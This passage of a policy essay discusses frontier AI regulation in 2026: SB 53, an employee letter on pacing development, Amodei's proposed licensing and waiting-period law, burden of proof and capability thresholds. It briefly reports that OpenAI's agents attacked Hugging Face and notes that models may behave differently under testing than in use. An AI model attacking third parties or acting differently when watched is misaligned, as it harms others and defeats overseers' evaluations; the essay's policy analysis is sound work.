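SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework closer to law, because the developer can face a penalty for breaking it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. The law is still an improvement, because the developer can't keep the change secret, and journalists and employees can compare the two versions.

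Companies sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on Amodei's second essay, Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Its shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic is free to end them.

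### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposal

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the attack, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

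The letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. This made it easy to sign, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company. The request was also sensible. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without preparation, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. One response, a House bill called the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would set no limits. It would have the federal standards agency track how far AI is improving itself, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

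The companies' leaders soon went further. In June, Amodei had already said that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards, as it does with cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On September 12 he called for slower progress, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. His essay of November 30 outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier:

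- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
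- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models that passed set levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power over training and internal use is the largest change from June. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

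*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company deploys a new model. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

A wait of *w* days does not delay the next model by *w* days, because the company can keep working with its older model. If research with the older model goes at a fraction *s* of the speed possible with the new one, and the project takes longer than the wait, then

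delay = w × (1 − s)

If work goes two-thirds as fast with the older model as with the new one, a 90-day wait sets a company back 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back about five. If work goes only a fifth as fast, the 90-day wait sets it back 72 days. The rule would therefore slow companies down most when their models were improving fastest, which is when Amodei is most worried. A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many steps too small to trigger the wait.

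### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company is shaping the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that firms making many small, specialized models cannot. Amodei answers that the law would cover only companies near the frontier.

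That depends on the threshold the law sets. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October Sacks attacked a draft he attributed to Anthropic for treating any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, because at the computing prices projected for 2029, 10^25 calculations would cost about $3 million, which many startups could afford. Congress could meet the objection by raising the threshold over time or by exempting companies with little revenue.

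Sacks could be right about Anthropic's interests and still be wrong about the rule. General Motors had its own reasons for supporting unleaded gasoline in the 1970s, but removing the lead was a good idea anyway. Anthropic's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which is a big risk to take just to hinder startups.

Sacks also argues that companies worried about their models can simply slow down themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He is partly right about slowing down, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that they can pause for a while. But a company that slows down alone cannot make the others follow. Amodei warned that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger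 the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

A national law has the same weakness, because it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would combine such a law with tighter controls on chips, on remote access to data centers and on the copying of American models. He thinks the United States leads by six to twelve months, which is enough to allow short delays but not an indefinite halt. He rejects a general pause for this reason and because he believes companies can build AI safely.

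A government could also abuse the power to block models, for instance to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, though a careful process takes time, and a company may lose its lead while it waits.

The plan's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

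### Who would have to prove what

Robert Kehoe's rule let companies sell leaded gasoline until somebody proved that it harmed the public. American drug law instead requires a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. AI regulation is much closer to Kehoe's rule. A developer in the United States can release a model without first proving that it is safe, and even in Europe the developer assesses its own model and the Commission must then raise any concerns.

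Amodei compares AI with drugs, but his proposal is ambiguous about who has the burden of proof. The government could block a model that presented "an unacceptable risk", which might leave the government to prove the risk. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes a clearer principle from OpenAI, that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability.

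The choice matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as they usually will be for rare failures. If testers run a model 3,000 times and see no dangerous behavior, they can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 1,000 runs. A model that customers run a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

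The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither the necessary test methods nor a supply of certified assessors exists yet. If Congress put the whole burden on developers now, a strict regulator would have to block every new model, while a lenient one would accept whatever tests the developer had. It would be more practical to start with dangers that testers already know how to examine, such as hacking, and to rely on waiting periods and close monitoring for the others.

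### How much danger would be enough

The court that upheld the limits on leaded gasoline in 1976 let the EPA act on a significant risk, before anyone had proved that exhaust was injuring people. A standard like that would suit AI, because proof of harm might come only after a catastrophe. The EU already has a similar one, which lets the Commission order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern".

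The United States has no equivalent for AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, but uses the definition to decide what companies must disclose. Amodei's "unacceptable risk" would need a definition too, and small changes in the wording could be decisive. The EPA lost most of its asbestos ban in 1991 because the law required it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure. If Congress put the same requirement in an AI law, then before blocking a model, the agency enforcing it would have to show that closer monitoring or restricted access would not be enough. The EPA took ten years to prepare the asbestos ban, while AI companies replace their models within months.

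Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a federal agency needs clear authorization for decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency probably could not use an older, general safety law to block a frontier model's deployment.

### What a limit could measure

AI has no agreed equivalent of a microgram of radium, but there are several candidates, and each measures something different.

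| Measure | What is available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | Developers can estimate it in advance, and existing laws use it | A stable link to ability, since methods keep improving |
| Perplexity | A cheap, precise measure of how well a model predicts text | A link to dangerous skills or behavior |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Tests for some skills, including hacking | Assurance that the testers found everything a model can do |
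| Speed-up of AI research | Companies' own estimates | An agreed method that outsiders can repeat |
| Days of waiting | A number that evaluators can check in a company's records | Evidence of how many days are enough |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Downes notes that the paper refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity is usually defined as one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to each word that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, their geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8.

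Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a reasonable measure of general ability, but two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can make it much better at hacking, or much more likely to refuse requests, without improving its predictions.

Downes considers OpenAI's plan "a fancy way" of proposing no limits at all. OpenAI calls for "evolving" limits but has not shown how it would decide when to raise them. The limits on lead and asbestos also changed and were still real limits, but they became stricter as evidence of harm accumulated, whereas OpenAI's would presumably loosen as its safeguards improved.

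The committee that set the radium limit in 1941 could compare measurements of sick and healthy people, but nobody can make such a comparison for AI catastrophes. The Institute for Security and Technology says that measures of loss of control and self-improvement do not exist yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that work on protecting society against those risks is less developed than its work on hacking.

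The limit on lead is a more encouraging precedent. The EPA limited the grams of lead refiners could put in each gallon, not the amount that reached a child's blood, and did so without knowing what level in the air was safe. A limit on training calculations would also apply to an input. But the same number of calculations produces a more capable model each year, whereas a gram of lead stayed equally poisonous, so regulators would have to keep revising the limit and would need test results to decide when.

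### Whether a safer substitute exists

Lead and asbestos both had substitutes. For a new AI model, the obvious substitute is the previous one, which people have already used for months. If a regulator held back a new model for 90 days, customers would go without only its improvements over the old one for that time. When Anthropic paused its general releases, it could keep selling its existing models. A temporary block on an AI model would therefore be much less disruptive than a sudden ban on leaded gasoline would have been in 1925, when there was too little benzol to replace it.

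For many uses, companies could also offer a more specialized model, or one that cannot act without a person's approval. A hospital that wants help reading scans does not need a system that can break into computers. But developers are competing largely to be first, and there is no substitute for that. There may also be no substitute for certain benefits, such as a cure that only the most capable models can find.

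A substitute can bring its own hazard, as the gasoline additive MTBE did. If a regulator blocked a hosted model, which its developer could monitor and withdraw, some users might switch to a downloaded model that nobody could monitor or recall. An AI law could require regulators to compare a model with its likely replacements, as the Clean Air Act did for fuel additives, but regulators would have to finish the comparison within weeks.
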